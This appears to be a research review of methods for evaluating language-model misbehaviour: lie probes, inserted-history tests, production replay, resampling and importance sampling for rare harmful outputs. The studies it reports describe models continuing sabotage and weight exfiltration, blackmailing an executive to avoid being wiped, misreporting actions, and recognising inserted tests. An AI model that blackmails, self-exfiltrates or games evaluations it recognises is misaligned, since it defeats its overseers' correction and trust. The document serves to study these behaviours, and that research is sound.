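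The probe's scores for natural lies and natural truths differ by 4.2, which gives an AUROC of 0.999 if the scores follow a normal distribution. Most of this difference comes from the words of the answer, since the false answer scores 3.0 even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. With the false answer held fixed, changing the prompt adds 1.2, and the AUROC falls to 0.80. The probe would therefore be a mediocre detector of the reason for the lie, even though it seems almost perfect when natural lies are compared with natural truths.

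The 1.2 may still overstate the effect of a reason to mislead, because the false answer is expected after the prompt that includes such a reason and surprising after the neutral one. The researcher could remove this difference by replacing the neutral prompt with the game used by Gupta and colleagues, in which the model gives only wrong answers. The model would then be likely to write the same false sentence after either prompt, and could represent it as false both times, but only one prompt would include a reason to mislead somebody.

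The wording of the prompt could also explain part of the effect. To test this, a third prompt could mention lying but ask for the truth, for instance by saying that a colleague had lied about the same question. If the true answer scored 0.9 after this prompt, compared with 1.0 after the prompt that leads to lying, the probe would mostly be detecting the mention of lies. Testing the probe on wordings absent from its training data also helps check whether it is responding to the wording.

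None of this proves that the model uses what the probe detects. Jayabahu tested this by pushing activations along the direction of the probe that had detected the secret number perfectly. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, this made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful. A stronger push on a similarly trained Qwen model made 57% of answers truthful when the secret number was 1. But he pushed every answer the same way, so the push may just have made the model more likely to say "1". The result would be more convincing if the push made the model tell the truth whichever number was correct.

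## Behavioural tests that start from an inserted history

A behavioural test records what the model does next, so it avoids the question of what a probe detects. To find out whether an AI agent would stop partway through a harmful task, a researcher can write the first steps, put them into the context as the model's own work, and let the model take the next one. The researcher then doesn't have to wait a long time for the model to start such a task by itself. But if the model stops, it may have done so because the task is harmful or because it detected that the history isn't its own.

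### Tests of whether a model carries on with misconduct

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind with 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic enough. The researchers cut each transcript just before one of its later harmful steps, gave the tested model the preceding part as its own history, and had it write one more response. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the response continued the misconduct and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

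GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with only 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models admitted the earlier wrongdoing far less often. Claude Opus 4.5 admitted it in about 48% of responses, and most models in under 10%.

The test makes sense given Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue trying to copy itself out once it believed it had begun. A model that reliably stops after a momentary lapse should be safer. A scheming model would also struggle to pass the test on purpose, because it would have to object to every inserted history without ever exposing its own real misconduct, which means telling the two apart every time.

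That last argument fails if models can recognise insertions. Suppose that a model takes some of the inserted histories for its own work and treats the others as somebody else's. Its measured rate is then

P(continues) = P(takes it as its own) × P(continues, given that) + P(treats it as inserted) × P(continues, given that)

A hypothetical model that continues the misconduct in 6% of the histories, and takes 88% of the histories to be inserted, could get that score in two ways. If it never continues the histories it takes to be inserted, it must continue half of the remaining 12%, which it takes to be its own. If recognition makes no difference to its behaviour, it continues 6% of the histories regardless of who it thinks wrote them.

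A model might also refuse the content no matter who wrote it. This is closer to good conduct, but the wrongdoing in the transcripts is blatant. A model that drifts into misconduct by small steps, each with a reason that seemed convincing at the time, may never face a history that is so obviously wrong.

### Detection and resistance on harmless preferences

Misconduct is poorly suited to measuring recognition because a model may disown it out of disapproval, as the Qwen models probably did with harmful prefills. Wang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions and seven rewordings of each. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if the model made the same choice all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 346 and 673 for each of seven other models.

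The inserted text was the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer (about 25 words), or a complete earlier answer followed by a user request for a final choice. In the main runs, the tested model had written this text itself when instructed to argue for one side. Half of the insertions argued against the model's usual choice and half for it.

The researchers scored detection and resistance separately, and either can occur without the other. The model detected an insertion if it answered "not me" rather than "me" when asked afterwards whether somebody had inserted any of its text. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The model resisted if its final position differed from the one in the inserted text.

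The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its preference:

| Where the text went | Answered "not me" | Answered "not me" but kept the inserted choice | Answered "me" but departed from the inserted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | About 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about unaltered text, so that answer was good evidence of an insertion, but "me" was weak evidence against one. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost no insertions.

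Across all models, types of insertion and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. That figure compares average rates, so it doesn't show whether detection and resistance go together within one model's responses. They did go together when the inserted text was altered reasoning. Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6% of these trials, and the table implies that the rate was about 68% when it later answered "not me" and 38% when it answered "me".

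Even this link doesn't prove that recognition leads to resistance, because the models were asked about authorship last. If a model had already reversed its position, its text contained two conflicting views, which is a good reason to suspect an insertion. Opus 4.5 cited such a contradiction in half of the cases where it detected a complete earlier answer and explained its reasoning. Asking some models about authorship before they continue would help to show whether recognition comes before resistance.

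Detection also depends heavily on how the model is asked. The default question mentioned prefill attacks, and Opus 4.5 detected less in every condition when Wang and colleagues removed that phrase. It detected much more when they let it reason before answering. Under the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95% of altered reasoning.

Nearly all of its explanations in that condition pointed to visible thinking tags. Opus 4.5 doesn't accept text in its real, hidden reasoning, so the researchers used a visible block instead, which Opus seldom writes in reply to a casual question. The tags could therefore suggest an insertion regardless of who wrote the text. But the unaltered replies printed in the paper begin with the same kind of block, and the model can have called at most 8% of unaltered replies foreign, because its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered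 text) was 96%. It must have used some other cue as well, so its stated reasons are a poor guide to how it detects insertions.

### What style and preference contribute

To separate the effect of wording from that of opinion, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. They then estimated odds ratios, which show how much each change multiplied the odds of detection and of resistance. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

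| Model | Detection: text opposes preference | Detection: another model's wording | Resistance: text opposes preference | Resistance: another model's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 0.6 |

For the Claude models, unfamiliar wording mostly affects detection. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 35% to about 72%. The small effect of wording on Opus 4.5's resistance disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between questions. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, reacted to the opinion and not to the wording.

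The very large ratios for the effect of preference on resistance mostly measure how firmly a model holds its preferences. Answering as usual counts as going along when the inserted text argues for the model's usual choice, and as resistance when the text argues against it. In the first case, the model has no reason to change its answer. In line with this, Opus 4.5 resisted more on questions it had answered more consistently beforehand, while its detection rate stayed flat.

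Imitating the tested model's style had the opposite effect from rewording. When the researchers showed the model five of its own ordinary answers before it wrote the text to insert, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell to 6% for altered reasoning and to zero for the other two insertions. Resistance also fell, but by less. Either recognising the inserted text had caused some of the resistance, or the imitations were more persuasive.

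A model that fails to detect inserted text may detect it when the difference in style is larger. Gemma 3 27B answered "not me" for 96% of insertions rewritten in babyish internet slang, but for only 1% of those rewritten in capital letters.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with 331 weightier questions, on everyday ethics and on whether the model would claim, for example, to want more power. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the alteration fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. Essentially none of the 493 resisting continuations called the text an insertion. The model attributed the text to a loaded question or treated it as its own mistake, in one case writing "No wait, that's overthinking this." So a model can usually resist text it objects to and still not identify it as inserted.

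### Disowned histories in longer tasks

In the test with misaligned transcripts, the researchers also asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the histories. This figure has no control. Nobody had a set of transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had committed serious misconduct by itself, so it's unknown how often the model would disown its own misconduct.

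Results from harmless tasks show why the control matters. Wang and colleagues had six models produce three kinds of transcript, then asked each model about its own transcripts and other models'. One kind came from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software projects, and the other two came from Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user to test another. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance. The first number is for a simple question about authorship, and the second is for a question that also explained prefill attacks and listed signs to look for.

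| Model | Software bugs | Ordinary chats | Harmless agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0, 76.7 | 52.3, 52.3 | 50.0, 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3, 86.3 | 49.8, 58.7 | 49.3, 63.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0, 58.2 | 74.0, 72.9 | 73.0, 77.7 |

Opus 4.5 did no better than chance on the harmless agent tasks when asked the simple question. These tasks were counterparts of the misaligned ones, and the question closely resembled the one that produced the 88%. Much of the 88% therefore probably reflects the content of the misaligned transcripts, unless those transcripts were much easier to recognise as foreign. They may have been somewhat easier, since another model had invented everything in them, including the results of the agent's actions.

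A model can also disown nearly every transcript. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for other models' transcripts and for most of its own successful ones. A figure of 88% from such a model would not show that it can tell its own transcripts from those of other models.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the fix had worked, which has little to do with who wrote it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the work and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." In a test with inserted misconduct, the same tendency could lead a model to disown a history because the work went badly.

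The other influence was a fault in the testing software. When it reloaded transcripts by GPT-5.2, it added hidden tags containing an encoded message identifier to the assistant's turns. The researchers' log viewer didn't show the tags, but the tested model could read them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it hadn't written the text. On ordinary chats, its measured attribution rate was 10% without the tags and 34% with them. On software tasks, the rate fell from 51% to 43% with the tags, but with 47 transcripts in each condition, that is a difference of about four answers. Checking the raw requests sent to the model would catch such faults.

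### Whether recognition inflates safety scores

Wang and colleagues warn that a model's ability to recognise tampering could lead developers to overestimate how well aligned it is. Their results on ordinary continuations make this danger look smaller. They took 198 conversations from two public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in most versions, and asked 14 models to continue helping. Explicit mentions of tampering stayed below 1% for every model, whether or not the researchers had replaced a turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned it without being asked.

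The models could often detect tampering better when asked about it. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to give higher probabilities of tampering to replaced turns than to original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers inserted an irrelevant passage about a programming tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100%, but when told to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage.

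This test gives little evidence about whether a model recognises its own writing. Claude Opus 4.6 had written neither the original turns nor the replacements, so it only had to detect that one turn didn't match the others. It hardly ever objected in either condition, even though it had written none of the history.

If a model doesn't mention an insertion, that doesn't prove the insertion had no effect, as the experiments that replaced "the" with odd words also showed. Opus 4.5 often departed from an inserted preference and then answered "me". But this silent resistance depended far more on the content of the text than on its style. The simplest explanation is that the model returns to what it would normally say, which is evidence of good conduct if its normal answer is the safe one.

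For these models, objections to the content probably explain most of the low continuation rates, and recognising that the text was inserted explains less. That could change as models become more suspicious. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that its context might contain inserted text, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the type of insertion. A model that learned to expect insertions in tests might react this way without a warning, and its scores would then rise even if it behaved no better after its own lapses.

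Given the effect of style, researchers could rewrite the misaligned transcripts in the tested model's own style, check that detection falls, and measure continuation again. If the model then continued the misaligned behaviour more often, recognising the inserted text had probably been improving its score. If the rate stayed the same, the model was probably reacting to the content. Wang and colleagues tested imitation only on the preference questions.

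Even if the model did not recognise that the history was inserted, its score would show only how it tends to act given that history, because the history leaves out whatever would have led this model to act that way. A model with a goal of its own might continue misconduct that serves that goal but abandon misconduct that someone else wrote into its history.

### Replayed production conversations

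Inserted histories can be real and harmless. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how a new OpenAI model would behave after release. They cut each conversation at one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Any earlier assistant turns came from an older model, so they are forced text for the new one. The method follows a December 2025 post by three of these researchers on evaluations built from production traffic.

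Replay samples the situations that users actually create, whereas a continuation test puts the model in a situation it would rarely reach. The rate of bad replies in replay is therefore a forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by grading real conversations in the same way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts for several GPT-5 models were off by a median factor of 1.5. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, however, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

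For research on forced text, the most useful result is a breakdown of the errors. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, then had it continue conversations that GPT-5.4 had begun, using the same software for both. The difference between the two rates shows the effect of starting from another model's conversations:

| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | What it measures |
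|---|---|
| Replays of GPT-5.2's conversations against replays of GPT-5.4's own | The effect of the older conversations |
| Replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations against its real replies | The effect of the testing software |
| Replays of GPT-5.2's conversations against GPT-5.4's real replies | The total error in the forecast |

The worst total error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from the imperfect copy of the production software. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

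Forced history distorts the results only moderately when the conversations are ordinary ones begun by a closely related model. But the comparison doesn't isolate authorship, because the two sets of conversations also came from different weeks, when users may have asked for different things. The effects of authorship and timing could partly cancel. Conversations cut at the user's first message also dilute any effect of authorship, because they contain no earlier assistant turn.

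Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assistant's turns. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. The older models' style and two years of change in what people ask may both have contributed to the difference.

OpenAI presents replay as a way to prevent models from realising that they are in a test. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests. This is strong evidence that real requests look real. But in the replays used for this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. No turn came from a different model, so the result can't show whether a new model notices an older model's turns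 in its history.

The researchers extended the method to coding agents by having another model simulate the agent's tool responses. When a judge compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Both endings followed the same history, so this test also does not show whether that history looked foreign to the model that continued it.

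### Which models still accept inserted text

Prefilling used to be an ordinary product feature, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for setting a format or keeping a character consistent. But Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it through any provider, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from Agno, a software framework for AI agents. An error message quoted in a June 2026 forum thread, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reads, "The conversation must end with a user message."

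This restriction prevents outside researchers from forcing the opening of a reply, but they can still supply complete earlier turns followed by a new user message. Wang and colleagues could therefore show Opus 4.6 whole conversations and ask about them.

A later restriction affects histories that contain reasoning. Anthropic returns a model's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the system now checks whether anything before such a block has changed since the model produced it. If so, the request fails unless the developer chooses to have the block removed. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic added it to stop people from editing conversations to extract Claude's reasoning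 and train other models on it.

For an affected model, a researcher can no longer alter an early message and keep the genuine reasoning that followed. An invented history would have to omit reasoning blocks, although Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that this model's reasoning can't be turned off. Assistant turns without reasoning might therefore suggest that they were inserted, but no one has published a test of this.

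Anthropic itself can still run prefilled tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety-test report that accompanies the release, Anthropic says the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6 but better on most measures of alignment. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models, which makes any improvement on an artificial test harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate section on prefilled continuations, though its broader behavioural audit may include some.

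Support for inserted text is inconsistent among other developers. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 developers, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They checked whether each combination would continue an unfinished assistant sentence instead of starting again, and 23 passed all three attempts. The eight models with enough stable preferences for the main benchmark were three Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini Flash models and three models with downloadable weights, from Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can insert any text, including in its reasoning. Increasingly, only the companies that make the newest closed models can fully control the history those models are given.

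## Resampling and rare-event estimates as alternatives to written text

An inserted history usually leaves out whatever would have led the model to write it. A researcher can reduce this problem by letting the model write every word and only choosing among its samples. In resampling, the researcher keeps the model's own response up to some point, deletes the rest, and has the model continue from there many times. To study how expressing doubt at that point affects what follows, the researcher selects continuations that begin with an expression of doubt instead of writing one by hand.

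Resampling can only supply sentences that the model writes fairly often. If 5% of continuations begin with doubt, 20 samples will produce one on average, but if only one in a million does, it will take about a million samples. Forced text does not show how often the model would reach the forced state by itself, and estimating very small rates requires other methods.

### Measuring the effect of a sentence

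In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a test designed by Anthropic. The model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair, and some models respond by blackmailing him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models (two Qwen models, a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Llama-based Nemotron model). They drew 100 continuations for each sentence in these traces, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

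For a sentence Sᵢ, let A be the outcome when Sᵢ stays in place, and A′ the outcome when the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ there instead. The importance of Sᵢ is

importance(Sᵢ) = KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

To compare meanings, the researchers used a small network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They counted Tᵢ as different from Sᵢ if the cosine similarity between the two was below the median. For example, with two possible outcomes, if blackmail follows 60% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.18 nats.

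A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, which can make an important idea look unimportant. The researchers therefore also measured a sentence's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling it survives. In each round, they resampled from the sentence, searched the new continuation for its closest match, and started another round from that match if it was close enough. A stricter measure of importance uses only the continuations in which the idea never comes back.

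Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", lasted about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category in all four models. Their strict importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that blackmails 60% of the time, a value of 0.003 means a change of about four percentage points, which is less than the sampling error from 100 continuations. Sentences that planned a course of action scored higher. Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are rationalisations more than causes.

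The result for planning sentences is partly circular. A typical one proposes to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair. A continuation that never contains such a plan will, almost by definition, seldom end in blackmail, so these sentences must have high strict importance.

The low score for survival statements doesn't have this problem, but it applies only to the statements, not to the motive. Every continuation starts from the same emails, where the model reads that the company is about to wipe it, so deleting a remark about survival leaves the reason for the remark in the prompt. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their finding isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation.

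Resampling can also distinguish a sentence's effect from a correlation. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to interview the candidates. "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time, but the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision, so the sentence had almost no effect. By contrast, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised one résumé's acceptance rate by 7.5 percentage points.

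### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues then compared forced sentences with resampled ones in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences were meant to discourage the model by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, considering consequences, pausing, questioning the approach or suggesting an alternative. Some forced sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the resampled sentences, the model wrote a batch of candidates at the chosen point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

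The three kinds of forced sentence mostly had almost no effect on the final rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing the rate by up to 100% for some targets. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen points in the traces.

The immediate effects differed far less. A judge looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and classified what the model did next:

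| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: plan changed | Blackmail: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 25.7% |
| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 17.8% |
| Resampled | 67.4% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 7.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones but had little effect on the outcome. One possible explanation is that the model soon returned to its original plan. Another is that a change of plan can lead either towards blackmail or away from it, so the effects of handwritten sentences may partly cancel. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" moved the model away from an idea about the executive's passcode and towards exploiting his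 affair. In another, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" led the model to consider writing to the board about business risks.

The handwritten and resampled sentences that the researchers compared probably also differ in meaning. Under "consequence", the handwritten example is a question about the action's potential consequences, while the resampled one is "Is there an action required for that?" Under "pause", the handwritten example is only an instruction to think more carefully, but the resampled one appears to be "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", which is an alternative to blackmail. The model generates resampled sentences in response to the particular idea before them, so they can be more specific than a sentence written to fit any trace.

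Sampling can't explain the difference, because typing the same sentence at the same point would have led to the same later probabilities. Resampled sentences must be more effective because of their words and how these fit the context. They may work better because the model assigns them high probability, or because their content is more relevant.

Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it compose sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, which suggests that high probability alone isn't enough. A better test would compare a likely sentence with an unlikely one that makes the same point about the same plan.

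The advantage of resampling also varies by subject. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate approach more often than resampled ones did (64.7% of the time, compared with 55.1%). All of these experiments inserted single sentences, most of which expressed general hesitation. An explicit instruction, or a reminder repeated at many points, could have a larger effect even if the model would never have written it.

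### Reasoning transplanted from a hinted prompt

Longer pieces of forced reasoning can change a model's answer considerably. Macar and colleagues gave a small distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence, placed the truncated trace after the same question without the hint, and drew 100 continuations each time.

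The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted piece got longer, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to go back.

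This is the same shortcut as instructing a model to lie, then replaying the lie without the instruction. The removed text still affects the result through the words it led the model to write. These traces were probably only mildly off-policy, since they discussed the right question in the model's own style.

Part of the increase would occur without any hint, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the wrong answer, and the later sentences of such traces argue for that answer or state it. A control would transplant traces in which the model reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those traces raised the rate just as much, the experiment would show that arguments for an answer are persuasive, but not that hinted reasoning has a special bias.

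### Detecting altered reasoning

A model might resist handwritten sentences because it notices the tampering. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems. The models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four large open models and three sets of difficult questions. The researchers altered half of the traces and told the models that alterations were possible. Accuracy was usually modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of a trace, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance. Without the warning, the models performed at chance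 throughout.

The models detected changes to another model's trace about as well as changes to their own, so they probably relied on general signs that something was wrong. When told that a trace contained an inserted, irrelevant step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one question set, but they located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent of cases. In a related test, detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step.

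Given these results, explicit suspicion probably doesn't explain why handwritten sentences have a weak effect. Altered text can still have an influence, since models also respond to insertions with doubt or surprise that they don't report. The newest closed models may be better at detecting alterations. Napa and colleagues could not test them because their providers don't allow prefilled reasoning, although Claude Opus 4.5 detected most alterations to visible reasoning under the strongest prompting.

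### The probability of a string and of a behaviour

Resampling shows what follows a sentence the model sometimes writes. For an opening that the model almost never writes, the missing factor is the probability of getting there, the quantity that reversed the ranking of models A and B in the earlier example. Teacher forcing gives this probability for any particular string. If the string has n tokens with an average surprisal of s nats, its probability is e^(−ns):

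| Text | Average surprisal | Probability of the exact string |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens, far off-policy | 3 nats | About 3 × 10⁻³³ |
| 25 tokens, close to the model's own writing | 0.3 nats | About 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first number means that nobody will ever see the model write that exact string by chance, but the behaviour itself may be far more common. For example, if a model always refuses a request, with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token, any typical 25-token refusal has a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻⁴, because the model can word its refusal in many ways.

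The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, and there are far too many to list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹²⁸ possible strings of 25 tokens. If 10²⁹ of them expressed the behaviour and each had a probability of 3 × 10⁻³³, their total probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used three measures of how likely a query is to get dangerous chemical or biological information from a model. They correspond closely to the distinctions above:

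| What they measured | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| The probability of one fixed sentence that contains the information | The probability of a string |
| The probability of a key word, after forcing the earlier words of that sentence | A conditional tendency |
| How often the key word appears in freely sampled responses | A disposition, as far as the key word identifies the behaviour |

The first two take a single pass through the network, so Jones and colleagues used them for most of their experiments. They note that the first may not reflect how likely a useful answer is, and that the second assumes an attacker who can prefill responses.

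### Weighting samples from an altered model

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, estimates a rare behaviour's probability without listing strings. The researcher makes an altered version of the model, called the proposal, that produces the behaviour often. Each sampled response then gets a weight that corrects for the alteration. If p is the original model, q is the proposal, and B(y) is 1 when response y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, then

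P(behaviour | x) = E[B(y) × p(y | x) / q(y | x)], with y sampled from q

If the proposal is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write some harmful response, that response gets a weight of 1/1,000. The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as the proposal can produce every relevant response that the original can.

A prefill test is an incomplete version of this calculation. Its proposal distribution always starts with the forced opening and then continues as the original model would, so every response has the same weight, which is the opening's probability under the original model. Prefill tests usually leave this weight out. Even with it, they would miss harm that follows other openings.

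In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a proposal distribution that fixes both problems in principle. They steered the model's activations towards unsafe answers using the refusal direction. In some versions, the steered model wrote the first few tokens and the original model wrote the rest, so the probabilities of the later tokens cancel and the weight depends only on the opening. The result resembles a prefill test with many sampled openings, each weighted by how likely the original model was to write it.

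### Why the weights can go wrong

The weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models build up. As an illustration, let the logarithm of each token's ratio vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the others, and let every sample from the proposal show the behaviour. If the total follows a normal distribution, the variance of the weights relative to their squared mean is e^(0.09n) − 1 for n tokens:

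| Length of response | Relative variance | Samples needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 8.5 | About 850 |
| 50 tokens | 89 | About 8,900 |
| 100 tokens | 8,100 | About 810,000 |

For a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵, ordinary sampling would need about ten million responses for the same precision. Weighting would therefore still save work for 100-token responses, but not for much longer ones unless the two models were more alike.

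Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Let μ be the true probability, N the number of samples, and r the proposal's own rate of the behaviour. Then

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first part shrinks as the proposal shows the behaviour more often. D measures how unevenly the proposal covers the different ways the original model would produce that behaviour, and it is zero if the proposal makes each of them more likely by the same factor.

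An invented example shows how poor coverage can mislead. A model leaks a secret with probability 10⁻⁵, quoting a file in a tenth of these cases and summarising it in the rest. The proposal quotes the file in half of its responses but summarises it in only one in 10,000. A researcher who draws 1,000 samples will see about 500 quotations and, in about 90% of runs, no summaries. The estimate will then be about 10⁻⁶, ten times too low, yet the weights will look stable. In most of the remaining runs, a single summary with a huge weight will raise the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁵, nine times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but hardly any single run comes close to it.

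Yang and colleagues likewise note that the weights they observe with their own method can't prove that the proposal covers routes they haven't seen. A researcher who writes a forced opening also has to guess which route the model would take to misbehave, and the results won't reveal a wrong guess.

### Tests of rare-output estimates

Angell and colleagues first showed why such estimates matter. They put 313 harmful requests to five chat models and compared one response, always using the most probable token, with 10,000 sampled responses per request:

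| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave any. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo show that the judge's error rate was well below that for those two models, but the rate could differ between models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

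The weighted estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. But at that level, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one harmful answer, so the brute-force figure is very uncertain too. The paper also includes estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check.

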